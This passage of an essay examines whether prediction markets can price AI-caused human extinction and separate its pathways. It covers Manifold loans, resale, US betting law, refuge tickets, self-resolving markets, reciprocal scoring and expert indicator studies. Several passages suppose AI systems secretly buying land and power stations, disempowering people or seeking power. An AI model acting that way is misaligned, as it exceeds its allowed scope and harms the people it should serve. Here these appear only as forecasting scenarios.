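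Waiting for a payout distorts prices in ordinary markets too. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a market that puts a 3% chance on Jesus returning in 2026. Anyone who bets against it ties up 97 cents to earn three. The essay points out that delay pulls prices towards 50%, because the favoured side always costs more to hold. Low probabilities therefore come out too high, which is a problem for any market on a small risk.

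### What loans of mana change

Manifold lends traders part of their stakes back so that long markets don't tie up all their mana. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a Ṁ100 bet on a fair coin that settles after a week, made by a trader who values mana 1% less for each day he has to wait. Each day Manifold lends him 1% of the stake still tied up, and it takes back the whole loan when the bet settles. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to him without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with them. If Manifold instead paid him 1% daily interest on the position, the bet would be worth −Ṁ0.07. The essay concludes that loans only change when payments happen, so any impatient trader still loses on a fair bet.

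However, a week is too short to show how much loans can help an extinction market. If a trader were lent 1% of her remaining stake each day, she would have about 63% of the original stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year, with nothing to repay until 2100. If she discounts at 3% a year, waiting costs her about 1% of the stake instead of 89%. She also gets most of the money back while she is alive to spend it, so the loans provide the refund that was missing from the die example.

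The present rules allow much less than this. Manifold offers every user a daily interest-free loan of 1% to 3% of their positions, but the total can't exceed the user's equity (positions minus debts) unless the user pays for a higher membership tier. Loans against any one market can't exceed 5% of equity, so someone with Ṁ10,000 in equity could borrow at most Ṁ500 against the pathway market. Paying members can also take out margin loans, but these cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, which is far too expensive for a wait of decades. Loans are available only on markets with more than ten traders, so the companion market, which had nine in May 2026, didn't qualify.

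A cap on total borrowing also puts long markets at a disadvantage, because mana borrowed against one position leaves less to borrow against others. One user raised this problem in response to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), which introduced the margin loans, and argued that the cap would push people into short markets, where the same borrowing produces profits sooner. Manifold had also begun paying 5% annual interest on open positions, which would have helped compensate traders for long waits. It soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

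Better loans or interest wouldn't make extinction prices more accurate. In the plain market, only the long wait stops profit-seekers from buying NO until YES costs nothing, so fully solving the waiting problem would drive the YES price to zero. In the pathway market, traders would no longer lose money by taking part, but they would still earn the same whichever answer they bet on.

### Selling before the end

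Traders don't have to hold their shares until the market settles. Someone who buys at 40% and sells at 70% makes a profit before any extinction occurs. This could raise the price of gradual resource monopolisation relative to that of an engineered pandemic, because a slow pathway is more likely to show signs in advance.

Suppose the monopolisation answer stands at 40%, and companies run by AI systems then start buying up farmland on several continents. Other traders take this as a sign of monopolisation and bid the price up to 70%. A trader who bought 100 shares for Ṁ40 can sell them for Ṁ70 and keep the Ṁ30 profit for as long as the squeeze lasts, which may be decades. A pathogen released without warning would kill holders of the pandemic answer before its price could move, so they could not sell at a profit. Traders who think ahead might therefore pay more for the slow pathway than they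 think its probability justifies. This could explain part of the lead that Kendiukhov reported for the "slow squeeze".

That is an inference from how the shares pay, not from trading data, and the effect may well be small. Somebody has to buy at 70%, and that buyer must also resell, with less time left. If everyone traded only for profit, nobody would want to be the last buyer, and nobody who foresaw this would buy earlier in the hope of reselling. The scheme works only if some traders buy because they believe in the pathway.

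Manifold's rule on void markets weakens the incentive further. When Manifold voids a market, it returns the stakes and takes back any profit that users made by selling early, even if this leaves them with a negative balance. The early buyer would therefore keep her Ṁ30 profit for good only if humanity died out. If the farmland purchases turned out to be harmless and Manifold voided the market in 2100, she would have to give the profit back, though she would have had the use of it until then.

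The price should also move when no warning signs appear. If a squeeze would show signs decades ahead, each year without them makes a squeeze a less likely cause of any extinction that comes soon, so the price of the pandemic answer should rise. Its holders could then sell at a profit before an outbreak, even with no warning of a pathogen. The slow pathway keeps some advantage, because a sudden extinction can come before the price has adjusted, but the advantage is smaller than the farmland example alone suggests.

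In very small markets, other traders' whims probably matter more than any of this. A little trading doubled OpenAI's price in the companion market on Manifold, which doubled the paper value of existing OpenAI shares, though selling many of them would have pushed the price back down.

### A poll weighted by mana

If profit doesn't set the price, traders' opinions might. A comment under Kendiukhov's post called such markets "mana-weighted polls" and gave the pathway market as its example. The commenter found the results interesting, but advised readers to interpret them as polls of this kind.

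People who trust the prices more reply that Manifold's traders can't win cash in any market, so the missing payout matters less to them than it would to a professional gambler. These traders, they argue, bet what they believe. Some cite as evidence that prices in markets on the overall risk from AI have been around 5% to 10%, close to the results of expert surveys.

The first part of that reply is plausible, since a trader can put an opinion on record by spending just Ṁ20 on "engineered pandemic". But a price above zero doesn't prove that traders are sincere when a market runs for decades, because the wait alone would deter people from buying NO. A plain extinction market with a deadline three months away would be a better test. Buying NO would then be an almost certain profit, so if YES still stood at 5%, some traders would have to be either giving up easy mana to state their view or ignoring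 the payoffs.

The match with surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. Many traders have seen the survey results, and traders and survey respondents read the same arguments about AI, so they could easily be wrong in the same way. The match is also on total risk, not on the pathways to extinction. And if agreement with a survey is the only reason to trust a market, we could use the survey without the market.

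Unlike a poll, which counts each person once, a Manifold market gives traders' opinions different weights depending on how much they spend and when. Suppose ten traders give the pandemic a 20% share and an eleventh gives it 80%. The average opinion is about 25%, but if the eleventh trader is willing to spend more than the others, he can move the price to 80% and hold it there. In a market on next month's election, the other ten would bet against him because they would expect to win his mana. In the pathway market, they can expect only their own stakes back, possibly in 2100, so his price may stand for years. Someone who wants to make a point could do the same, for example by pushing up the price of a company they dislike in the companion market.

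The weights carry some information, because users earn mana by forecasting well on other questions. A trader with a large balance may have a good record on elections or product launches, so giving such traders more influence could improve on a simple average. However, users can also buy mana with real money or earn it through daily tasks, and each decides how much to spend on extinction. Someone with an excellent record may spend nothing because of the payoffs, while others may spend a great deal because they have strong feelings about AI. Bad forecasters in this market never lose mana to good ones, so nothing corrects the weights over time.

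A price of 30% on the pandemic therefore roughly reflects the combined opinion of a small group of volunteers, weighted by how much each chose to spend. It is still evidence of what they think, but it lacks the financial incentive for accuracy that distinguishes a market from a survey.

### Real money and the law

Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known real-money prediction sites, appear not to list questions on human extinction, though they do list smaller disasters. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* describes contracts on these sites about whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States and whether there will be a megaquake by a certain date. By mid-January 2025, Polymarket users had bet more than $1.2 million on the Los Angeles wildfires. But Polymarket later removed a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media, The Block reported in *Senate passes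 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026).

American law already limits such contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, can ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. It can also add similar activities to this list. According to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026), the CFTC asks first whether the contract depends on an occurrence or contingency, then whether it involves a listed activity, and finally whether it is against the public interest. It may ban the contract only if all three answers are yes.

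In 2011 the CFTC adopted a rule that banned all five categories without defining them or requiring the public-interest test. The law firm Cahill notes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has caused a dispute. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed clearer definitions and a 90-day review. *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the agency had sent a final rule to the White House by late November.

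Extinction isn't one of the listed activities, so under existing law, whether the CFTC can ban a contract may depend on the pathway. If terrorists released an engineered pathogen, the event would involve terrorism, and the CFTC could ban a contract on it. Gradual resource monopolisation, however, might involve only lawful purchases of land and energy. An exchange might then be able to offer contracts on some pathways but not others, and the remaining contracts wouldn't cover every way AI might cause extinction.

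The U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026) would probably remove this difference. The Senate passed the bill on November 19, 2026, and the House has until January 3 to approve it. As introduced, it would prohibit listing contracts "relating to war, death, and similar activities". According to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*, the bill would add the deaths of individuals to the categories in the CFTC's rule, and would write the ban into federal law so that the CFTC couldn't lift it on its own. The ban would probably cover contracts on human extinction, whatever the pathway. Manifold's play-money markets would probably be exempt, because the bill applies to companies registered with the CFTC.

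One of the bill's sponsors, Senator John Curtis, argued that nobody should have a financial incentive to profit from terrorism, war or another person's death. An extinction contract held until extinction provides no such incentive, because nobody can collect. The chance to resell it earlier could. A trader who holds "gradual resource monopolisation" gains from anything that makes that outcome look more likely, and could try to fake evidence for it. Pietruska reports a similar worry from a commenter on Polymarket's wildfire markets, who pointed out that anyone betting against containment had a reason to commit arson.

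Legalizing a plain extinction market wouldn't make it informative, either. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* notes that Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on positions, so NO buyers there would lose less by waiting than they do on Manifold. They would have more reason to push the price of extinction towards zero.

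## Can a market pay out without waiting for extinction?

Traders can't collect winnings after human extinction, so a market on extinction has to reward them either before the disaster or in a future where humanity survives. Each option changes what the price measures, and only some of the resulting prices can distinguish extinction by an engineered pandemic from extinction by gradual resource monopolisation.

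### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes tickets to a disaster shelter, which people could buy now and which would stay valuable until shortly before extinction. His imagined refuge is in a mine, with years of food and power. It houses forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a stated period.

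A buyer can profit from such a ticket before any disaster happens. Someone who thinks the danger is greater than the price implies can buy tickets and sell them for more when other people become frightened. The last buyer doesn't need to resell, because the ticket may save her life.

The ticket is valuable only in disasters that the refuge's residents survive, so expecting a disaster that would kill them too gives traders no reason to pay more for it. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that humanity could recover from 100 survivors living close together, partly because groups of about 70 people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. His refuge would hold 80 people, which is between those figures. A disaster that left only them alive would count as extinction under the 5,000-survivor threshold, but not in the strict sense.

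Ticket prices also depend on interest rates, the local economy and how rich people are. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that offers similarly basic comforts but little protection, such as a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug beneath it. Hanson's example of a refuge is a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. People would trade refuge tickets for resort tickets, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would signal the risk. If an economic boom raised both prices, their ratio would stay roughly the same.

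A simple model shows how the ratio responds to risk. Let *v* be the value of an ordinary stay in either place, and D a disaster during the ticket's period. Let *s* be the amount by which the refuge raises the holder's chance of surviving D, and *L* the value she puts on surviving. Then

ratio = (*v* + P(D) × *s* × *L*) / *v*

Suppose a stay is worth $5,000, the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the refuge raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, and the holder values survival at $5 million. Protection adds $2,500 to the ticket's value, so the ratio is 1.5.

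Hanson also proposed tickets that are valid only if a named event happens first, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The resort ticket's price would rise with the chance of that event. The refuge ticket's price would also rise with the chance that a disaster followed in which the refuge helped. For AI, one pair of tickets might require a confirmed release of an engineered pathogen, and another might require companies run by AI systems to own a fifth of the world's farmland. If C is the required event,

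refuge price − resort price = P(C and D) × *s* × *L*

This difference is what traders pay for protection in that scenario. With *L* still at $5 million, it could look like this:

| Pathway | Chance that the required event and the disaster both happen | Gain in survival chance from the refuge | Price of protection | Share of the two prices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.04% | 50 points | $1,000 | 97% |
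| Gradual resource monopolisation | 0.06% | 1 point | $30 | 3% |

Monopolisation is the more likely disaster in this example, but it accounts for only 3% of the money because a shelter hardly helps against it. Four years of food wouldn't last through decades of monopolisation, and an AI that controls land and energy could cut off the refuge's supplies or take it over. A reader could recover the probabilities by dividing each price by the refuge's effect on survival, but nobody knows those effects well. If the refuge raised survival under monopolisation by 2 percentage points instead of 1, the same $30 would imply half the probability. The effect is uncertain even for a pathogen, because new residents arrive every six months and could carry an infection that had not yet made anyone ill.

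Joshua Fox, who has a bet with Hanson about which kind of advanced AI will come first, notes two further limits in *Bets on an Extreme Future*: ticket holders need time to reach the shelter, and the people running it must still honor tickets. A commenter on *Refuge Markets* expected those in power to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson replied to this kind of worry by arguing that the prices need only a substantial chance that tickets will be honored, and that doubts about this would distort advice about a policy only if the policy affected that chance.

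That reply works better for comparing policies than for comparing pathways. Courts, contracts and guards might still function in the first days of an outbreak but not by the end of a slow monopolisation, so traders would discount the monopolisation ticket more heavily than the pandemic ticket. Refuge ticket prices could therefore help track pandemic risk over time, but they would be a poor way to rank it against monopolisation. Hanson also expected that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost of the refuges and that someone would have to subsidise them.

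### Paying traders by a later forecast

Fox suggests betting on how people will bet in the future, when they are closer to the event and probably know more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows how to pay traders on a similar principle. The payouts don't depend on knowing what happened, so the market can close and pay everyone within weeks.

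Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report the market has a small fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last trader becomes the reference, and the market pays earlier traders according to how well their forecasts match hers. The final *k* traders, including the reference, receive a flat fee instead. If *k* is 45 and the chance of ending after each report is 1/95, about 95 people take part on average, and each has a 62% chance of being paid for their forecast's match with the reference rather than receiving the flat fee.

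The score is the negative cross-entropy between the trader's forecast *q* and the reference forecast *r*:

score = *r* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose a trader reports a 0.3 chance that the pathway would be an engineered pandemic, and the reference trader later reports 0.6. The first trader's score is 0.6 × ln(0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.7), or about −0.87. A report of 0.6 would have scored about −0.67, the highest possible score against that reference.

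The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, so it subtracts that forecast's score from hers. If the previous forecast was 0.2, its score was about −1.05, and a trader who moved it to 0.3 earns 0.19. If the previous forecast was 0.5 and she moved it to 0.3, she loses 0.17. If all the traders repeat the same number, they all earn zero.

A trader who doesn't know what the reference forecast will be does best by reporting the average of what she expects it to be. That average is her own belief if later traders see her forecast, take it as honest and update correctly, because she then can't predict which way they will disagree with her.

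She might still gain by exaggerating, because confident agreement scores better than hesitant agreement. Two traders who agree on 0.9 score −0.33, while two who agree on 0.5 score −0.69. A trader who leans towards yes could therefore report more confidence than she has, to pull the reference trader the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by placing at least *k* reports between each scored trader and the reference. If each of those reports adds new information, together they weaken the effect of the exaggeration until honesty scores best.

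They prove that honest reporting is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning no trader can expect to gain by misreporting as long as she believes the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational and risk-neutral and share the same prior beliefs. It also assumes that each trader has some private information, which is independent of the others' information given the true answer.

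Their mathematics also shows how many traders such a market may need. Suppose each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Their bound requires 45 later traders to guarantee that a trader expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it requires 149. These are worst-case figures, so a smaller market might work in practice, but the companion market on responsible organisations had nine traders in all.

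The independence condition is a more serious problem for markets on AI extinction. Traders read many of the same essays and follow the same company announcements. If a popular argument for the slow squeeze contains a mistake, a hundred traders may repeat it, and the earlier ones will be paid for matching the last. Traders don't start from the same beliefs either, since much of the dispute over AI risk is about what to assume before looking at any particular evidence.

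The design has an advantage over refuge tickets for separating pathways, though, because the usefulness of shelters doesn't affect the price. A designer can ask directly whether an engineered pandemic would be the cause if AI made humanity extinct. The market needs no refunds, and a low chance of extinction doesn't shrink the reward as it does in an ordinary conditional market. But the design handles only yes/no questions, so Srinivasan and colleagues suggest one market for each answer. The payments wouldn't make the separate forecasts add up to 100%, so a reader would have to reconcile them.

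### What anchors the price?

Suppose most traders in a self-resolving market expect the final forecast to be 60% because everyone else seems to expect that. A trader who knows better can't profit by betting against them and waiting for the outcome, as she could in an ordinary market, because the outcome doesn't determine the payouts.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compare the danger to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, but they think such markets might still work. Traders who want to coordinate need something they can all see, and the only obvious candidate is the question itself, so a convention of answering it at face value may arise. They also point out that share prices usually follow company fundamentals even though no final event reveals what a share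 was worth.

In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. He objects that a market whose shares pay its own closing price is a bubble with no fundamental value, and he sees no reason to expect it to work except that people may prefer to be truthful. The comparison with company shares is weak, because a company can pay dividends or attract a buyer, while a claim on other traders' opinions about extinction has no such source of value. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues has a better theoretical foundation than paying the closing price, but it also relies on traders expecting one another to be honest.

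Self-resolution has been used in markets on psychology experiments. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, Forsell and colleagues (2019) invited psychologists to bet on whether the findings of 24 studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. The markets predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Lehmann recounts that the repeat studies took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and no participant objected. This suggests that people can accept such a settlement as fair. But the traders had placed their bets believing that real results would settle them, so the episode provides little evidence of how people would trade if they knew about self-resolution from the start.

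Experiments that announced the rule in advance have been small or hard to interpret. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams found similar trading in self-resolving and ordinary markets, but they had only six participants. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a larger experiment in which participants drew balls from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but Lehmann notes that very few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so some may not have known which kind of market they were in. In another experiment he reviews, with 78 participants, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes/no questions they did no better than chance.

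Lehmann also describes a simpler game in which rewards for agreement made people less honest. Each player received a private signal, reported it and earned money based on how the report compared with another player's. Over repeated rounds, players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. The game made this easy, since it displayed the possible earnings and honest reporting took no effort. Forecasting does take effort, so paying forecasters can motivate work that the game didn't require.

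Someone could also manipulate the result. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, a 2024 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, if a market simply pays its closing price, a manipulator can push the price wherever he likes and nobody has a reliable reason to push back. Random stopping limits his influence: if two traders out of ten are manipulators, the chance that one of them sets the final forecast is about 20%, according to the same post.

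The same post identifies a bias in markets that stay open for years so that the last trader can learn from how AI develops. If AI kills everyone before traders learn anything new, no later trader will be there to reward those who predicted it. The market would therefore tend to overprice a slow squeeze relative to a sudden pathogen. Early resale may cause the same bias in Manifold's pathway market. Closing the market within weeks avoids most of this bias, but then the last trader knows only what people know today.

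### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring applies the same principle to groups of forecasters without any trading. Each group estimates a probability, and its reward depends on how close its median is to another group's. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce accurate answers because, if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

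*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies testing the method. In the first, as Lehmann describes it, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored against real outcomes, to be scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, or to a comparison group with neither incentive. Those who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those scored against outcomes, spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources. Both groups were more accurate than the comparison group.

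This is the best experimental result for any of the designs here, but the conditions were favorable. The reference team were known experts, and the researchers scored them against real events, so participants had good reason to think that the truth was the best guess at the experts' answers. No group can have such a record on extinction pathways. Lehmann adds that the experiment didn't test the method's central idea, which is to divide similar forecasters into groups that predict each other, and that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

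The second study did use two teams of experienced forecasters, who estimated how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, which shows that they could predict each other's estimates. But nobody could check whether either team was right, because that would require knowing what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't choose.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores on questions such as extinction, where feedback is slow or never comes. Reciprocal scoring is the easiest of the designs to apply to pathways, because two teams could estimate every pathway's share, with the shares required to total 100%, and be paid the same week.

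Its weakness is that it discourages people from using information that only a few have. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Group medians reduce the problem but don't remove it. A biologist who knows why one kind of pathogen would be unusually hard to stop may expect that the other team's median won't reflect her reason, and so leave it out of her estimate. The problem would be worst for unfamiliar pathways, since the other team may never have thought of them.

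### Asking the survivors

Some markets pay traders according to what a panel of experts concludes after humanity has survived. One is Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, about what the right estimate of AI risk was in 2023. Its price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. That price reflects the estimate traders expect the panel to give, which can differ a lot from their own.

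One commenter predicted enormous hindsight bias, since the panel will know that nothing fatal happened. Another replied that people have assessed the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without hindsight bias. But even a panel free of that bias would give low answers on average, because it meets only if humanity survives.

Suppose a trader thinks the risk in 2023 was either 80% or 10%, with equal probability, so that her overall estimate is 45%. Suppose also that by 2100 the experts will have worked out which it was. Humanity survives in 20% of the high-risk cases and 90% of the low-risk cases, so if the panel meets at all, the chance that the risk was high is only

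(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

She should expect the panel's answer to be 0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 23%. She would therefore trade the market down to 23% even though she believes the risk is 45%.

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* our survival tries to correct for this. Its panel will describe the chance of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a Beta distribution, which represents an uncertain probability by two numbers, α and β. The average estimate of the chance of survival is α / (α + β), and each observed success adds one to α. Survival counts as one success, so the market's creator will subtract one from the panel's α before paying traders. If the panel chose α = 4 and β = 2, this would raise the average estimate of extinction risk from 33% to 40%. α and β have separate markets, and the one on β had three traders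 in May 2026.

The correction works if survival is the only thing the panel has learned. By 2100, however, the experts may also know a lot about how dangerous AI systems turned out to be. In the example above, a panel that had established a 10% risk might choose α = 90 and β = 10. Subtracting one from α would raise its estimate only from 10% to 10.1%, so the trader would still be paid mostly in worlds where the experts had reassuring findings.

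Neither market is about how AI would cause extinction, but a creator could ask a similar panel how AI would have killed everyone if it had done so. Survivors might find useful evidence, such as records of a failed attack with a pathogen, or proof that an AI system had been buying power stations through shell companies before someone stopped it. They could also test whether a pathogen stored in a laboratory would have spread.

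The evidence would favor pathways that can fail halfway and leave traces. An outbreak that killed a million people would make the pandemic pathway vivid, whereas a method that works completely or is never tried would leave nothing to study. Survivors would also have to judge how far a squeeze would have gone if it hadn't been reversed. Historians of the Cuban Missile Crisis have one possible war to consider, but a panel on AI extinction would have to compare many disasters that never happened. Traders would be betting on which story the panel found most persuasive, and they would wait decades to be paid.

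### Paying the pessimist first

In a simpler arrangement that needs no panel, the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. If the pessimist is right, he will have had the money to spend before extinction.

Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017 with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

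Ignoring interest, the two sides break even if the chance of extinction is 50%. But Caplan could have invested his $100 for the thirteen years. At a real interest rate of 3%, it would have grown to about $147, so the break-even probability *P* satisfies

$147 = (1 − *P*) × $200

which gives about 27%. If both men cared only about the money and used that interest rate, the bet would show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 27% and Caplan put it below. It wouldn't show how far above or below.

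Even that much depends on the interest rate. Someone willing to borrow at a real rate of 6% should accept Yudkowsky's side even with no fear of AI, because the bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5%. A comment under Fox's essay reports that Hanson raised a similar problem with inferring beliefs from the interest rates on long-term loans, which many other factors affect. The bet was also small enough, at $100, that either man might have taken part just to put his opinion on record.

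Larger bets would reveal more but would require more trust. The optimist has to believe that the pessimist will still be able to pay in 2030, but a pessimist who sincerely expects extinction has good reason to spend the money before then. The optimist could demand that the pessimist set aside $200 as security, but then the pessimist would have less to spend before extinction than if he hadn't bet.

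No prepaid bet of this kind can separate one extinction pathway from another. Suppose two people both put the chance of AI extinction at 30%, but one expects a pathogen and the other a slow squeeze. They can exchange money today, and they can exchange money later if humanity survives. The value of any such bet to either of them is

money received now + (1 − P(E)) × money received later

where a payment counts as a negative receipt and the later sum is in today's value. Their disagreement appears nowhere in this expression, because it concerns only worlds in which neither can pay the other.

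A series of bets with different repayment dates could at least show when people expect the danger to come. Terms that implied little risk before 2030 and a great deal by 2060 would fit a squeeze lasting decades somewhat better than a pathogen released next year, but they would fit a pathogen released in 2059 just as well as the squeeze.

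## Can earlier, observable events stand in for extinction?

Traders can bet on an event that would come before extinction and that they expect to survive, and the market can pay its winners as usual. If the event would also change the estimated risk of extinction, it is an indicator, and the market's price carries information about that risk. Forecasters first estimate the chance of extinction if the indicator happens and if it doesn't. Traders then bet on whether it will happen.

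With E for "AI causes human extinction" and C for the indicator,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

Suppose forecasters put the risk of extinction at 30% if AI systems lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts by 2030, and at 5% if they don't. If the market price of a lockout then rises from 20% to 40%, the overall risk of extinction rises from 10% to 15%.

Of the three numbers on the right-hand side, trading can correct only the probability of the indicator. Someone who predicts frozen bank accounts better than the market can make a profit by 2031. Nobody can profit from a better estimate of P(E | C), because a market on it, like a plain extinction market, would never pay a living trader who bought YES. The two conditional estimates therefore have to come from a survey or from traders who don't care about profit. They can also go out of date. If news makes the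 indicator more likely but also shows that AI systems are easier to control than people thought, the formula will overstate the rise in risk unless forecasters revise their estimates.

### Asking experts for warning signs

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a systematic way to find good indicators. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and included interviews with 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters. The experts came mainly through recommendations from the institute's funder and contacts, and they were unusually worried about AI. Thirteen put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The study defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

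Each interview lasted about an hour. The expert gave an overall estimate of the risk, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The expert picked the best one and gave a new estimate, assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of successive events that shows how much each would change the probability of extinction. The institute offered $1,000 to any interviewee whose answers led to one of the most valuable questions.

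Many answers were too vague to settle a bet, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with precise rules. One expert, for example, feared an incident in which AI took away many people's control over some important part of their lives and society responded weakly. The writers called this "administrative disempowerment" and set numerical thresholds for bank accounts, voting, travel, internet access, and housing and jobs. They left out the weak response, which later made the indicator harder to interpret.

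### How much an answer would teach

An event that would terrify forecasters is a poor indicator if they are almost certain it won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore scored each question by its value of information, which weights the change in a forecast by the chance of each answer:

value of information = P(C) × D[P(E | C), P(E)] + P(not C) × D[P(E | not C), P(E)]

D measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old probability *q*. It is zero when they are equal:

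D[*p*, *q*] = *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The most valuable possible question would reveal for certain whether AI will cause extinction, and its value is

maximum = −P(E) × ln P(E) − (1 − P(E)) × ln(1 − P(E))

The study reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum, which is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. These percentages are usually small. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and think a certain event has a 50% chance of happening. She would raise her estimate to 0.15% if it happened and lower it to 0.05% if it didn't. The question would remove only 1.7% of her uncertainty, even though her estimate would be three times as high after one answer as after the other.

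One forecaster in the study also put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but expected administrative disempowerment to change it far more. This forecaster gave disempowerment only a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction to 10% if it happened. Without it, the risk would be about 0.05%. The formula gives a value of 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.00791.

The same figures contain something close to a pathway share. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that disempowerment comes first, given that AI causes extinction, is

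P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E) = 0.005 × 0.10 / 0.001 = 50%

So half of the extinction risk this forecaster saw came from scenarios in which disempowerment happened first, by 2030. But the figure doesn't show how people would be killed, because an AI that had taken over banking and housing might still use a pathogen.

### Eight forecasters and a ninefold difference

Eight superforecasters scored the questions. Seven had the official title, and the eighth had a comparable record. They first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used those answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

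The final comparison set 13 questions from the interviews against 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions with later deadlines, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

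The table shows average figures for five of the leading indicators. The experts are a separate group of eleven, and only four to six of them answered any one question.

| Indicator | Chance, according to superforecasters | Factor by which it would raise their estimate of extinction risk | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | not asked |
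| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling, to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |

One forecaster can dominate an average of eight. The forecaster with the 25% score accounted for nearly all of the 3.6% average for administrative disempowerment, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Three of those seven wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction, and one would have lowered it. Leaving out the 25% score would cut the ninefold advantage to about sixfold, judging from the published averages. The top score in the table also depends heavily on one forecaster's strong opinion. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues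 found no significant difference between any two individual questions, so the order in the table could easily change with another eight people.

The comparison also favored the interview questions because most of them had passed a screening in which the same eight people took part, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. To check the screening, the researchers included two questions drawn at random from the half that scored badly. These reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions. The ninefold figure therefore reflects the combined effect of the interviews and the screening. Platform users also pick questions because they find them interesting, not as clues to extinction, so a deliberate search for clues ought to do better. The study supports that conclusion but doesn't establish how large the advantage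 is.

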